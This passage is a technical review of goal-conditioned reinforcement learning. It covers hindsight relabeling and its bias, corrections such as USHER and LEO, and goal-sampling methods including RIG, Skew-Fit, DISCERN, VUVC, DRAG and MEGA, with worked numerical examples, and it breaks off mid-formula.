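The paper presents the new objective as a lower bound on the old one. This is true when returns are zero or more, because log(1/p) is never less than 1 − p. The test tasks give rewards of 0 or −1, which reverses the inequality unless a constant is added to the rewards. The replay rule does not depend on the bound. In practice, the algorithm ranks stored episodes by rarity and replays each in proportion to its rank, so even the rarest is replayed only about twice as often as it would be under uniform replay.

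With this modest change, Zhao and colleagues raised the success rate of DDPG without HER on pick-and-place from 39 to 76 per cent, their largest gain. (The gain in their table is 36.68 percentage points, but their text gives it as 39.34, which is the baseline's success rate.) The gains on pushing and sliding were about one point or less, and the average gain over six tasks was 9 points. The method also needed about half as many samples as the baselines to reach a given success rate.

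The commanded goals still came from the environment. If it never commands the far corner and the puck never gets there by accident, reweighting the buffer will not produce an example. Reweighting can therefore affect exploration only by changing the policy. The entropy of achieved goals did rise during training, which fits that explanation, since a better policy spreads the puck further under the same commands. Skew-Fit similarly favors rare states when choosing which goals to command, so the agent deliberately returns to those states.

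### Relabeling as inferring the task

HER began as a heuristic, and later work asked what it optimises. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, show that relabeling is an instance of it. Given a stored episode τ, the best label ψ follows the distribution

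q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp(R(τ, ψ) − log Z(ψ)),

where p(ψ) is the prior probability of the task and R is the return that the episode earns on it. The term log Z(ψ) measures how much return is available on that task, so subtracting it stops easy tasks from claiming every episode.

For example, suppose one episode earns 10 on task A and 1 on task B, while another earns 8 on A and 3 on B. Judged by raw return, both belong to A. If these are the only two possible episodes and the tasks are equally likely beforehand, log Z is about 10.1 for A and 3.1 for B. The formula gives the first episode to A with probability 0.88 and the second to B with the same probability. The final strategy is the special case in which missing the goal at the last step incurs an infinite penalty, so the only possible label is the state reached at that step.

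If this account is right, HER's labels are too narrow. When two stored paths cross, one running from A to B and the other from C to D, the opening steps from A are also good steps towards D, because the agent could switch paths at the crossing. Final-state relabeling never labels those steps with D. In a small grid world built this way, Q-learning on the HER data reached only some of the goals, while Q-learning with labels from inverse reinforcement learning reached all of them.

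Eysenbach and colleagues' method learned at least as fast as every alternative on six larger simulated tasks, and it was the only method that learned on sparser versions of two of them. Randomly chosen goals were also surprisingly competitive and beat final-state relabeling on some tasks, although Andrychowicz and colleagues had found random relabeling the weakest strategy. The tasks may explain the difference. In most of the later ones, a robot had to move its own body, which it does in every episode, whereas a box in the earlier tasks stayed still until the arm learned to move it.

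The theory also predicts that relabeling stops helping once the policy is optimal, because the commanded goal is by then already the right label.

### Relabeling as imitation

An agent can also treat its relabeled episodes as demonstrations. Goal-conditioned supervised learning does this by training the policy to copy the stored actions, without a value function. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* argues that this ignores what the agent could learn from failure. If the agent aimed for one corner and the puck stopped in another, the actions were good for the second corner and bad for the first, but imitation trains the policy only on the success. The paper's method also uses the failure to reach the original goal as negative feedback.

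Zhang and Stadie show that HER's Q-learning is a selective form of imitation. They define imitation as reducing the divergence between two joint distributions over states, actions and goals. One comes from stored experience, with later states as the goals, and the other from the policy as it pursues commanded goals. Q-learning with rewards of 0 and −1 minimises a closely related objective, but it raises the value of an action only for the state that came immediately afterwards. In a deterministic world, no action could have reached that state sooner, though the same action may have been a poor step towards a state reached 20 steps later.

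If this is right, copying every relabeled action should hurt Q-learning, and copying only the good ones should help. Zhang and Stadie tested both on five tasks with discrete actions. Adding imitation of every relabeled action to HER lowered the average success rate on all five tasks, most clearly on a lunar lander, where it fell from 51 to 35 per cent. They then copied an action only when the value function estimated that it had brought the agent sufficiently closer to the goal. This raised the success rate on all five tasks, including from 86 to 96 per cent in a four-room maze.

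A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere should lead to the same best policy as a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, since the values differ only by a constant, which is 50 when γ is 0.98. Zhang and Stadie also predict that this large offset destabilises learning, and on simulated robot-arm tasks only the 0 and −1 version learned well. But the 1 and 0 version scored slightly higher on three of the five discrete tasks, which do not support such a strong conclusion.

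They also interpret the learned value as the negative number of steps to the goal, averaged only over attempts that reach it. For example, in a task that ends on arrival, an action that reaches the goal immediately one time in ten but otherwise never reaches it scores 0, the best possible value, while a two-step route that always works scores −1.

### When luck looks like skill

Relabeled data can produce the same mistake in an ordinary value function. Suppose an agent can reach goal g in two ways. A risky action reaches g in one step with probability 0.1 and otherwise traps the agent for the rest of the episode. A safe route always reaches g in two steps. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the risky action has a value of 0.1 and the safe route has a value of 0.9.

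If the learner relabels every episode with its final state, 10 out of 100 risky attempts receive the label g and 90 receive the label "trap". Every risky attempt labeled g succeeded, so the learner values the risky action at 1. The agent therefore takes that action and reaches g one time in ten, when it could have reached g every time.

Keeping some of the original goals puts failures back into the estimate. If g is the only goal ever commanded and one label in five is an original, the 100 attempts produce 50 successes and 90 failures labeled g. The estimate falls to 0.36, and the agent chooses the safe route. But if the environment commands 24 goals equally often and the agent tries the risky action at the same rate under each, few of the failures keep the label g. The estimate rises to about 0.92, and the agent chooses the risky action again. Varying the commanded goals, which helps coverage,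 can therefore make this bias worse.

Fresh experience partly corrects the error in this example, because an agent that takes the risk mainly when told to reach g will store more failures under that label. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) construct a case where fresh experience does not correct the error. They add an action that sends the agent to a uniformly random state and freezes it there. They prove that HER overestimates this action for every goal, and report that the agent learns to choose it every time. With 24 possible states and one label in five left as the original goal, the action succeeds about 81 per cent of the time in the relabeled data, but its true success rate is 4 per cent.

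The frozen agent's position doesn't depend on the commanded goal, so the mutual information between them is zero. Relabeling each episode with its final state makes the label always match the outcome, so the mutual information between label and outcome is log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. The agent's behavior hasn't changed, so high mutual information in a relabeled buffer isn't evidence of control.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the size of the distortion. Leaving out the commanded goal and the number of steps remaining, their result is

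p(s′ | s, a, g) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(g | s′) / p(g | s, a).

Here p(g | s′) is the probability that HER will pick g as the label once the next state is known, and p(g | s, a) is the probability before it is known. Relabeling multiplies each outcome's weight by the ratio of the first to the second. In the risky example, landing on g raises the probability of that label from 0.1 to 1, so the lucky outcome gets ten times its normal weight and the trap gets none.

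In a deterministic world, each action has only one outcome, so the ratio is always 1. Blier and Ollivier prove that HER is unbiased there if the agent can reach every target from every starting state. This probably explains why Plappert and colleagues, who warned about the problem, had not seen it in their simulated robot tasks.

### Correcting the bias

Giving the lucky examples less weight cannot fix final-state relabeling, because every example labeled g reached g, so there are no failures to weight more heavily. Any correction needs some goals that do not depend on the outcome.

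Blier and Ollivier choose all the goals for the main update this way. A randomly chosen goal almost never coincides with the state reached, so the original difficulty returns. They avoid it by shrinking the tolerance around each goal to zero and calculating the average contribution of the reward exactly. Each transition then raises the estimate for the goal just achieved, while a separate, independently drawn goal carries information between neighbouring states. The resulting methods are unbiased, but their estimates vary more than HER's from one sample to the next.

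USHER, a method from Schramm and colleagues, keeps hindsight goals and mixes in a small proportion of goals drawn uniformly from the goal space. Its value function takes two goals, one that directs the policy and one that defines the reward, and hindsight changes only the second. Another network estimates how likely each future goal is, and the algorithm uses those estimates to undo the ratio above. USHER requires about two and a half times as many network evaluations per update.

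In tests, HER learned to run a red light, while USHER waited for it to change. When a simulated robot threw a ball in occasional wind, USHER succeeded 75 per cent of the time and HER 55 per cent. A wheeled robot had to take a shortcut when it was open and go round when it was blocked. HER kept driving into the obstacle and succeeded about half the time in simulation, while USHER nearly always succeeded. On the physical robot, USHER reached 6 goals out of 10 and HER reached 4, but that is too few trials to tell which is better. USHER matched HER on deterministic arm tasks, where its correction was not needed.

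The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Schramm and colleagues cap the correction weights to keep the estimates stable, which leaves some of the bias in place. Performance was best with a cap of about 1.3. The derivation also assumes that the agent observes everything that affects what happens next, but the wind was hidden in the throwing task. Schramm and colleagues also believe that an earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, contains an error, because its proof assumes that the next state is independent of the relabeled goal, when the dependence between the two is the source of the bias.

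Other biases remain even in deterministic worlds. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) studies the error that arises when an update sums several steps of rewards from an older policy. It uses only deterministic tasks to keep hindsight bias out of the measurements.

### Updating on many goals at once

With a finite list of goals, a learner can avoid choosing labels by learning about every goal from every transition. Researchers proposed this in the 1990s, but the computation grows with the number of goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation with a network that takes only the state as input, not the goal, and outputs the value of each action for every goal at once. With 512 goals, this method, LEO, ran 34 per cent slower than learning about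 a single goal and 264 times faster than relabeling each transition 512 times.

It should also avoid hindsight bias. In the earlier example, all 100 risky attempts, including the 90 failures, would count towards g, so the estimate would settle at 0.1.

Matthews and colleagues tested LEO on a version of Craftax, a survival game with randomly generated worlds, where goals range from collecting one piece of wood to standing beside the final enemy. LEO clearly outperformed the same base algorithm with HER on the full game, but HER did better on a simpler version with 136 goals. LEO made progress on hard goals but often did worse on easy ones. The researchers attribute this to the network design, which has to divide its capacity among all the goals even though only one matters at any moment.

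Their remedy, Dual LEO, trains a conventional goal-conditioned network on the same experience and uses LEO as its teacher. Without this help, the conventional network never learned to collect coal. LEO learned a rough method, and its estimates then guided the agent when it was told to collect coal. The conventional network learned from the resulting successes and became much better at the task than LEO. So relabeling can help an agent reach a goal on command, provided that the agent has first reached that goal by chance under some other command.

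LEO needs a list of goals short enough for one network to output, so a fine grid over images would be impractical. For ant robots in mazes, the researchers replaced continuous positions with a grid of goals. LEO did best on the smaller maze and about as well as HER on the larger one.

*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses many goals to shape the policy instead of the value function. For a given state and commanded goal, it takes other goals from the same episode, averages the actions that a slightly older version of the policy would take towards them, and penalises the current policy for straying too far from that average. The paper proves that this method considers at least as wide a range of actions as copying successful episodes does, and reports better sample efficiency on navigation and manipulation tasks. However, a wider range is not necessarily better. The argument assumes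 that all states achieving the same goal are about equally well placed to reach the next. This fails, for example, when the goal is a position for a puck and the arm sometimes finishes on the wrong side of the puck.

### Hindsight in language-model agents

Relabeling a language model's failed attempt at a task requires working out what the attempt accomplished, whereas a puck's coordinates identify exactly which goal it has reached. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) uses the actual result of a wrong derivation to relabel it as a correct solution to a modified problem. It reports faster learning and higher final accuracy. The relabeled steps must be valid for the new problem, because otherwise training would reinforce the model's mistakes.

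Earlier projects on robots that follow written instructions mostly used new descriptions to enlarge fixed datasets. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to HER. When the policy fails at a task, the method identifies the tasks it did accomplish and trains on those while the robot continues to practise.

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) reports the broadest of these tests. Its method builds a written knowledge base from an agent's past attempts. A failed attempt provides advice about what went wrong, and relabeling it as a success at another task lets it also provide advice about what to do. Relabeling raised the proportion of successful examples from a half to about two-thirds and improved success rates on every benchmark and with every search method tried. The agent also carries out the relabeled task again, which gives some protection against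 hindsight bias because a lucky result will often fail to repeat.

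## Sampling goals from past experience: RIG and Skew-Fit

Hindsight relabeling still needs a source of goals for the agent to pursue. For a puck with known coordinates this is easy, because any point in the rectangle will do. It is harder when the agent's observations and goals are both camera images. Nobody can list the valid images in advance, and random pixels almost never form a picture of the table. The agent's past observations are all valid, so RIG and Skew-Fit both draw their goals from them. RIG samples each kind of goal roughly as often as it appeared in past experience, while Skew-Fit deliberately changes those frequencies.

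### How RIG sets and scores its goals

RIG first trains a variational autoencoder on a collection of images. The encoder turns each image into a code, and the decoder reconstructs the image from the code. Pong and colleagues later used a code of four numbers for each 48-by-48-pixel image in the pushing task. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that a code drawn at random from that distribution usually decodes to a plausible image.

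The codes never match that standard distribution exactly. Nair and colleagues therefore fit a Gaussian to the codes of the training images, with a separate mean and width for each dimension, and draw a code from it at the start of each episode. That code is the goal. The policy receives it along with the code z of the current image, and the reward is

r = −‖z′ − z_g‖,

the negative distance between the code of the next image and the goal code. To use the trained policy, a person supplies a picture of the desired outcome and the encoder converts it into a goal code.

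Nair and colleagues also tried a reward based on the encoder's probabilities, which weights each dimension by the encoder's precision. It did worse than plain distance, and they suspect that very small variances produced very large rewards. Rewarding the agent by raw pixel distance also led to slower learning. Pixel distance gives little guidance because once two images of the puck no longer overlap, moving them further apart barely changes the pixel difference.

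When RIG updates the value function, it draws half of the relabeled goals from the Gaussian and half from later states in the same episode. Unlike later states, the Gaussian can supply goals that the episode never approached. On the simulated pushing task, relabeling from either source alone worked much better than no relabeling, and the mixture worked best by a large margin. Nair and colleagues saw a similar benefit on robot-arm tasks with known coordinates, where adding goals drawn uniformly from the goal space worked better than relabeling with later states alone.

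On a physical robot arm, RIG learned to reach positions shown in images after about an hour of practice, or 10,000 samples. Learning to push a puck took about 25,000 samples. Over 15 test attempts, the puck stopped 4.5 centimetres from its target on average, compared with 14.9 centimetres for a version of hindsight experience replay that worked directly on pixels. That baseline had the advantage of practising on real images from the test distribution, while RIG had to generate its own goals.

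However, these results depend on the images used to pre-train RIG's encoder (10,000 for most of the simulated tasks). Nair and colleagues say the images came from a random policy, but Pong and colleagues, a group that includes Nair, say they were sampled uniformly from each environment's states. If the second description is right, the images already showed the puck all over the table, and a Gaussian fitted to their codes already covered the places the agent needed to practise. Nair and colleagues did get good policies when they trained the encoder from scratch during reinforcement learning, but for that test they narrowed the pushing task's goal space to three quarters of its width. The original experiments are therefore weak evidence that RIG can discover distant states by itself.

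### Why copied goals stay near the start

If the goal model fits past experience perfectly and the policy reaches every goal, the goals will have the same distribution as past states, and so will the new states. For example, if the puck has ended up at its starting position 70% of the time, on the left 20% and on the right 10%, those frequencies will stay the same. This holds for any distribution, including one in which the puck never moves. The agent reaches new places only by accident, through random actions, missed goals or codes that happen to decode to something new.

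An arm that misses the puck leaves it at the start, so failed attempts usually add no images of a displaced puck. Suppose 1 per cent of the stored images show a displaced puck, and the arm succeeds at half of the goals that require moving it. If each new model learns only from the latest round of experience, the share of these images halves every round. If the buffer keeps everything and the rounds are equally large, the share falls more slowly, but still reaches about 0.11 per cent after 100 rounds. At most one goal in a hundred requires the arm to push the puck, so the arm gets little of the practice that would raise its success rate.

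This collapse of the goal distribution is easy to overlook because the agent may reach almost every goal it sets. In the mutual-information objective, H(G | S) is low, as it should be, but H(G) is also low.

*Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids sampling goals by visitation frequency because doing so would favour states that a random policy tends to reach anyway. Its method keeps a queue of 500 goals and discards duplicates, so a state the agent has visited a thousand times counts no more than one it has visited once. Removing duplicates works when two visits to the same place produce matching entries, which is rare for camera images.

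### DISCERN's buffer of stored goals

The agent DISCERN, from Warde-Farley and colleagues, keeps a buffer of 1,024 past observations instead of fitting a goal model. It picks one of them at random as the goal for each attempt. At every step, the current observation has a one in a thousand chance of replacing an entry, so an entry lasts about a million steps on average. With random replacement, the buffer is a delayed sample of what the agent has been visiting, so the same collapse can occur.

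Warde-Farley and colleagues also tested a "diverse" rule for updating the buffer. When the algorithm considers adding a new observation, it picks a random entry from the buffer and compares how close each one is to the remaining entries. If the old entry is closer, the new observation replaces it. Otherwise, the new observation replaces it only one time in a thousand. Another picture of the puck at its starting position will therefore rarely replace one of the puck in a corner. The researchers found that this rule greatly increased the buffer's coverage, especially early in training.

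The rule measures closeness in pixels, so irrelevant changes also count as diversity. In the submarine game Seaquest, two images can differ mainly in the positions of the fish, which the agent doesn't control. DISCERN deals with this through its reward. It trains a classifier to pick the commanded goal out of five candidates, given the state the agent reached, and the reward comes from the similarity measure that the classifier learns. Fish positions don't help to identify the commanded goal, and the trained agent matched the submarine's position while ignoring the fish. RIG's distance between codes penalises a mismatch in anything the encoder represents, including things the agent can't control.

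DISCERN's tests on simulated control tasks were very unlikely to detect a collapse, because the test goals for all but one of the tasks were states reached by 25 random actions from the start. An agent that had practised only nearby goals could still have scored well.

### Skew-Fit's reweighting step

Skew-Fit changes the frequencies before it copies them. Pong and colleagues repeat the following steps:

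1. Draw goals from the current goal model, run the policy and store the states it reaches.
2. Use the model to estimate the density q(s) of each stored state.
3. Give each state the weight q(s)^α, where α is negative, so that rare states count for more.
4. Resample the stored states in proportion to their weights, and fit the next goal model to the result.

The agent can take its goals from the fitted model or directly from the resampled states. Both worked in the experiments.

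The weights come from importance sampling, a way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. If states are sampled with density p, weighting each by 1/p makes the sample act like one drawn from the uniform distribution. But p depends on the environment's dynamics and the current policy, neither of which is available as a formula, so Skew-Fit uses the model's estimate q instead.

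If the estimate is exact, the weights multiply each stored state's frequency p by p^α, so the new distribution is proportional to p^(1+α). With α = −0.5, the earlier puck frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are replaced by values proportional to their square roots, 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316. Dividing these by their sum, 1.600, gives new frequencies of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

| α | Start | Left | Right | Entropy |
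|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 bits |
| −0.5 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.47 bits |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 bits |
| −2.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.03 bits |

With α = 0, the method only copies the distribution of past experience. With α = −1, it reaches the uniform distribution in one step. With α = −0.5, it approaches the uniform distribution gradually. If the policy reaches all its goals, a second round gives probabilities of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, with an entropy of 1.55 bits.

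The exponent often causes confusion. *Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Kim, Lee and Choi, 2023) and *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) both write Skew-Fit's goal distribution as p^α. But p^α is the weight on each state already drawn from p, and using it as the density itself changes the method. With α = −1, the three positions would get probabilities of 0.09, 0.30 and 0.61 instead of a third each.

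### What α rewards

Castanet and colleagues show that Skew-Fit's reweighting solves an optimisation problem, which makes its implicit reward explicit. Their starting point is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on the least favourable data distribution that is still reasonably close to the real one. Written for an exact density p, the reweighted distribution q* is the one that maximises

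E[−log p(S)] − λ · KL(q* ‖ p), with λ = −1/α,

where S follows q* and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is a bonus for rare states, and the second is a charge for departing from past experience. The strength of that charge depends on α. When α is close to zero, λ is large and the goals stay close to what the agent has already done.

At α = −1, λ is 1 and the terms in log p cancel. Only the entropy of q* remains, so the sampler maximises coverage alone. When α is between −1 and 0, the objective also favours familiar states. Below −1, it favours rare states instead, so the sampler chooses them more often than uniform sampling would.

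Making α too negative can undo the benefit. With an exact density and a perfect policy, every round multiplies the exponent on the original frequencies by 1 + α. At α = −2.5, that factor is −1.5, so the goals in the table swing from mostly the start to mostly the right, then to 93 per cent the start in the next round, and the swings keep growing.

Pong and colleagues nevertheless used α = −2.5 successfully in one experiment, well outside the range covered by their proofs. This probably worked because their density estimates varied much less than the true density. If the estimate were proportional to p^0.3, for example, an α of −2.5 would have the effect of −0.75. Old experience in the buffer also dampens the swings. The effect of a given α therefore depends on the density model, so a value that worked with one model is only a starting point for another.

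### What the convergence proofs assume

The simplest of Pong and colleagues' proofs covers an exact density and a policy whose outcomes have the same distribution as its goals. For α from −1 up to but not including 0, each round flattens the distribution, and the sequence converges to the uniform one. (This proof, in their appendix, uses the letter α for the whole exponent, 1 + α in the notation above.)

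A second result allows for an imprecise model. Let p be the density of the reached states and q the model's estimate. At α = 0, the entropy of the reweighted distribution changes at the rate

dH/dα = −Cov[log p(S), log q(S)],

where Cov is the covariance over reached states. If the two log densities are positively correlated, making α slightly negative raises the entropy. The result guarantees only that some sufficiently small correction works, and does not say how small. Since α stays fixed during training, a value that is safe in one round could be too strong in another.

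According to a third result, any continuous procedure that raises entropy in every round, except when the distribution is already uniform, converges to the uniform distribution. However, the lemma measures the distance between two distributions only by the difference in their entropies, so a continuous procedure must turn distributions with equal entropy into distributions with equal entropy. Skew-Fit's step does not meet this condition. The frequencies (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.472, 0.028) both have an entropy of 1.16 bits, but with α = −0.5 the step raises the first to 1.47 bits and the second to 1.38. For a finite set of states, the proof works with ordinary continuity instead.

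A larger worry is that the proofs' conditions may not hold for a real agent. The policy must have some chance of ending in every state. Pong and colleagues note that occasional random actions can provide this if every state is reachable from every other. But as with reweighted replay, an outcome missing from the sample stays missing, and one that occurs once in a million attempts has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing among 10,000 stored states. In practice, the method spreads goals evenly over the states the agent has found and relies on chance to take it from the edge of those states to new ones.

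The correlation can also be negative. Suppose reflections at the puck's starting position make images of it there hard to reconstruct, and the model assigns densities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to outcomes whose true frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Reweighting with α = −1 changes the frequencies to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Entropy falls from 1.16 to 0.87 bits because the model assigns the lowest density to the most common outcome, so it is sampled even more often. Pong and colleagues expect the correlation to be positive in most cases, since the states come from attempts to reach goals generated by the model. That is more plausible once the policy is reasonably accurate than at the start of training.

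The third condition is that the reached states are at least as varied as the goals. A partly trained policy routinely breaks it, as the four-room example showed. To see the consequences, suppose again that half of the attempts to move the puck fail and leave it at the start, and that each round uses an exact density of the latest outcomes:

- With α = 0, goals away from the start disappear, as in the collapse described above.
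- With α = −0.5, the goals settle at 0.58 for the start and 0.21 for each side. They never become uniform.
- With α = −1, the goals are uniform in every round, although the puck still ends at the start two times in three.

The proof doesn't apply in this example, but reweighting still prevents the collapse. So Skew-Fit can be useful even when its guarantee doesn't apply, and a uniform distribution of goals is not evidence that the agent reaches states uniformly.

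### Making the density estimates usable

For images, Skew-Fit uses RIG's autoencoder as its density model, estimating each image's density from ten sampled codes. Pong and colleagues fix the variance of the encoder's output to keep the estimates from collapsing to zero, which would produce very large weights. They also resample the images by weight instead of multiplying each training update by the image's weight. When they trained on door images with strong weights, multiplying gave gradients with extremely large variance, while resampling kept the variance close to that of ordinary training.

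Early estimates are too unreliable to use, so in most of the image tasks the autoencoder trains on unweighted data for the first 5,000 steps.

Pong and colleagues tested the reweighting separately on a fixed set of images from a random policy, in which the door was nearly always closed. They scored each model on a balanced set of door images (lower is better). A model trained on balanced data scored 20,175.4, and an ordinary model trained on the skewed set scored 20,178.0. Skew-Fit, trained on the same skewed set, scored 20,175.9, closing about four fifths of the gap. Reweighting can therefore produce a balanced model of the door from unbalanced data, provided that some images show the door open.

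### The original experiments

Pong and colleagues first tested the goal sampler with an almost perfect policy. An agent in a four-room building moved directly to each goal it drew, with a random error of about 0.06 units. The building is 11 by 11 units in the main text and 20 by 20 in the appendix, but either way the error was too small for the agent to wander into new rooms by chance. To reach them, it had to set goals progressively further away. With α = 0, the goals stayed mostly near the start. With α = −1, they became nearly uniform over the building, and the entropy rose steadily across nine random seeds. This supports the account of collapse, since even a nearly perfect policy didn't spread out when its goals followed the distribution of its past states.

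In the next test, the agent also had to learn to walk. A simulated ant robot had to reach positions in a labyrinth. It received its coordinates as input and was penalized for its distance from the goal. Pong and colleagues compared Skew-Fit, with α = −2.5, with five alternatives, including hindsight experience replay, DISCERN's goal buffer, a GoalGAN-style generator and a bonus for visiting new states. Over six seeds, only Skew-Fit made significant progress. The other goal samplers mostly set goals near the start, and the novelty bonus overwhelmed the reward for reaching the goal.

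The agent then learned three simulated tasks from images alone: opening a door, pushing a puck and picking up an object. The test goals were spread uniformly over the valid states, a distribution the agent never saw during training, so practicing only a narrow range of goals would have lowered the score. Skew-Fit finished closer to its goals than RIG and the other methods did. On the pushing task, its final distance from the goal was half that of the same method with α = 0. Among the values of α tested from −1 to 0, −1 beat 0 on every task but was not always the best.

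Picking up the object shows the mechanism most clearly. All the agents occasionally lifted the object during the first 100,000 steps. After that, the rate of lifting hardly rose for most of the earlier methods and increased significantly only for Skew-Fit. Skew-Fit gave extra weight to the few images that showed the object in the air, set them as goals and so practised lifting more often. RIG's goals, by contrast, showed the object in the same place, and on the door task they always showed the door closed.

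Pong and colleagues trained a physical robot arm to open a door from camera images, without human-supplied goals or rewards for opening it. They tested each agent on five goals after every seven and a half minutes of practice. Plain RIG began to open the door only after five hours. Skew-Fit opened it occasionally after three hours and almost always after five and a half, reaching a 95 per cent success rate. The researchers judged success by eye. They trained only one agent with each method, so the result shows that Skew-Fit can work on a real robot, but not how much the outcome would vary between runs.

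In all these comparisons, RIG ran without its usual pre-training. This was a fair test of exploration, because pre-training on a uniform set of images would have revealed the states that the agent was supposed to find. But it also made the baseline weaker than the method Nair and colleagues had published. Skew-Fit changes the goals that the agent pursues, the goals used for relabeling and the images that train the encoder all at once, so we can't tell from the final scores which change mattered most.

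### Newer tests and successors

These results date from 2018 to 2020, and later methods have outperformed both RIG and Skew-Fit. VUVC, a method by Kim and colleagues, multiplies Skew-Fit's weight for rarity by a second factor. To compute this factor, they train several value functions from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ for each goal. The predictions differed little for goals the agent reached easily or could barely reach, and a lot for goals in between.

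The second factor is needed because choosing goals by rarity alone can waste practice. Kim and colleagues divide the goals that the policy can't yet reach reliably into those where attempts end in places more familiar than the goal, such as the start, and those where attempts end somewhere even rarer, which still extends coverage. Their analysis shows that the entropy of the agent's visited states can grow faster than under uniform goal sampling if the sampler picks fewer goals of the first kind and more of the second. This result also requires disagreement to be higher, on the whole, for rarely visited states.

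Even for a policy that reaches every goal, sampling goals uniformly is not the fastest way to even out the history. If 70 of 100 stored episodes left the puck at the start, adding 100 episodes with uniform goals would still leave it there in more than half of the total.

VUVC learned faster than RIG, Skew-Fit and the other baselines on all ten simulated tasks, with five seeds each. The tasks included mazes and robot arms, and some used images as input. Kim and colleagues also transferred VUVC's navigation policy to a wheeled robot in a real building without further training.

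Castanet and colleagues provide the most informative retest, because they vary only the encoder's training data. Their three agents all draw goals from the autoencoder's standard distribution. The RIG agent trains the encoder on an even sample of the buffer, the Skew-Fit agent on a reweighted sample, and the agent with their new method, DRAG, on a sample weighted by a separate neural network. The researchers tested the agents on four mazes and a robot arm boxed in by walls, with 82-by-82-pixel images as input, and measured the share of evenly spread test goals that each agent reached.

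Over 4 million steps and six seeds per task, RIG plateaued at a low success rate. In one maze it never got past the first U-turn. Skew-Fit often got past such bottlenecks, but its results were unstable. DRAG was more reliable and reached about 80 per cent of the test goals on average.

The comparison shows that collapse affects the codes as well as the choice among them. RIG's encoder had been trained on almost nothing from beyond the U-turn, so practically no code decoded to a place on the other side. No rule for choosing among codes could therefore set such a place as a goal. Castanet and colleagues tried adding four goal-selection rules to RIG, and even the best combination reached less than 60 per cent of the test goals. Practitioners working with image-based agents should therefore check what randomly drawn codes decode to before adjusting the goal sampler.

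Skew-Fit appears to be unstable because it weights each image separately, so two nearly identical images can get very different weights if the autoencoder reconstructs one of them badly. DRAG's weighting network changes slowly and tends to treat similar images alike. Making the density estimates more accurate by averaging over ten sampled codes instead of one slightly lowered the scores of both methods. The instability may be partly a result of the test's design, because the full Skew-Fit algorithm can also take its goals directly from the reweighted buffer, which this version did not do.

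The DRAG paper's table of settings gives λ as 0.01, but the best results in its sweep come from values between 10 and 100. Anyone reproducing DRAG should therefore check its settings in the code.

VUVC and DRAG both keep Skew-Fit's central idea of giving rare states extra weight, and exploration papers such as *DISCOVER* (2025) and *SUN* (2026) still cite Skew-Fit. In *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) released software that trains goal-reaching agents up to 22 times faster and completes millions of steps in minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, researchers could rerun comparisons such as the ant labyrinth with far more than six seeds.

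## Sampling rarely reached goals: MEGA and OMEGA

Even an ideal Skew-Fit sampler, which picks goals uniformly, sets most of them in places the agent already knows well. If an agent has explored a square region 20 cells wide, only 76 of its 400 cells lie on the edge, so the sampler picks an edge cell less than one time in five. MEGA, from Pitis and colleagues, instead picks goals the agent has rarely reached, which are usually at the edge. Their variant OMEGA gradually shifts training towards the desired goals.

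### When the desired goals are out of reach

MEGA addresses tasks where HER has almost nothing useful to relabel. Pitis and colleagues put every pick-and-place goal 20 to 45 centimetres above the table, instead of leaving half of the goals on it. An agent with HER then failed because random movements almost never lift the box.

For an off-policy learner, they reason, past commands matter only through the data they put in the replay buffer. They can't say exactly which data are useful. But every successful attempt at a goal passes through it, so they assume that visiting a goal more often gives the agent more useful data about it. The history of achieved goals, p_ag, should then cover the desired goals, p_dg. The mismatch to minimise is

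KL(p_dg ‖ p_ag) = Σ p_dg(g) log [ p_dg(g) / p_ag(g) ].

Suppose the only desired goal is a corner square of the table, and the puck has been there for a share p of the history. The divergence is then −log p. With natural logarithms, this is 2.3 when p is 10 per cent and 4.6 when p is 1 per cent. When p is zero, the divergence is infinite whether the puck stopped one square short or never moved, so the objective gives no guidance. Reversing the divergence doesn't help, because every episode adds the starting position to the history. The desired distribution gives that position zero probability, so the reversed divergence would always be infinite.

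The agent therefore has to expand the set of places it has reached before it can use this objective. Heading straight for the corner can lead into a dead end, so without better information, Pitis and colleagues have the agent expand this set in every direction at once. Their MEGA objective is to maximise H[p_ag], the entropy of the achieved goals in the whole replay buffer.

### How much one outcome adds to the entropy

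Suppose the buffer contains 1/η outcomes and the agent adds one more, whose current share is p. Pitis and colleagues score the addition by

ΔH = p log p − (p + η) log(p + η).

In a buffer of 100 outcomes (η = 0.01), the puck might have ended at the start 70 times, on the left 20 times and on the right 10 times. Another outcome on the right, with p = 0.1, then scores about +0.0125 nats, and another at the start, with p = 0.7, scores about −0.0065 nats. The formula omits the rescaling that makes the shares add up to one, which doesn't affect the ranking. With rescaling, the changes in entropy are +0.0144 and −0.0044 nats.

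In a large buffer, a new outcome raises the entropy when its surprise, −log p, is above the average for the history.

The agent chooses a goal, however, not an outcome. Let q(g′ | ĝ) be the probability of achieving g′ when the command is ĝ. In a large buffer, the best command maximises

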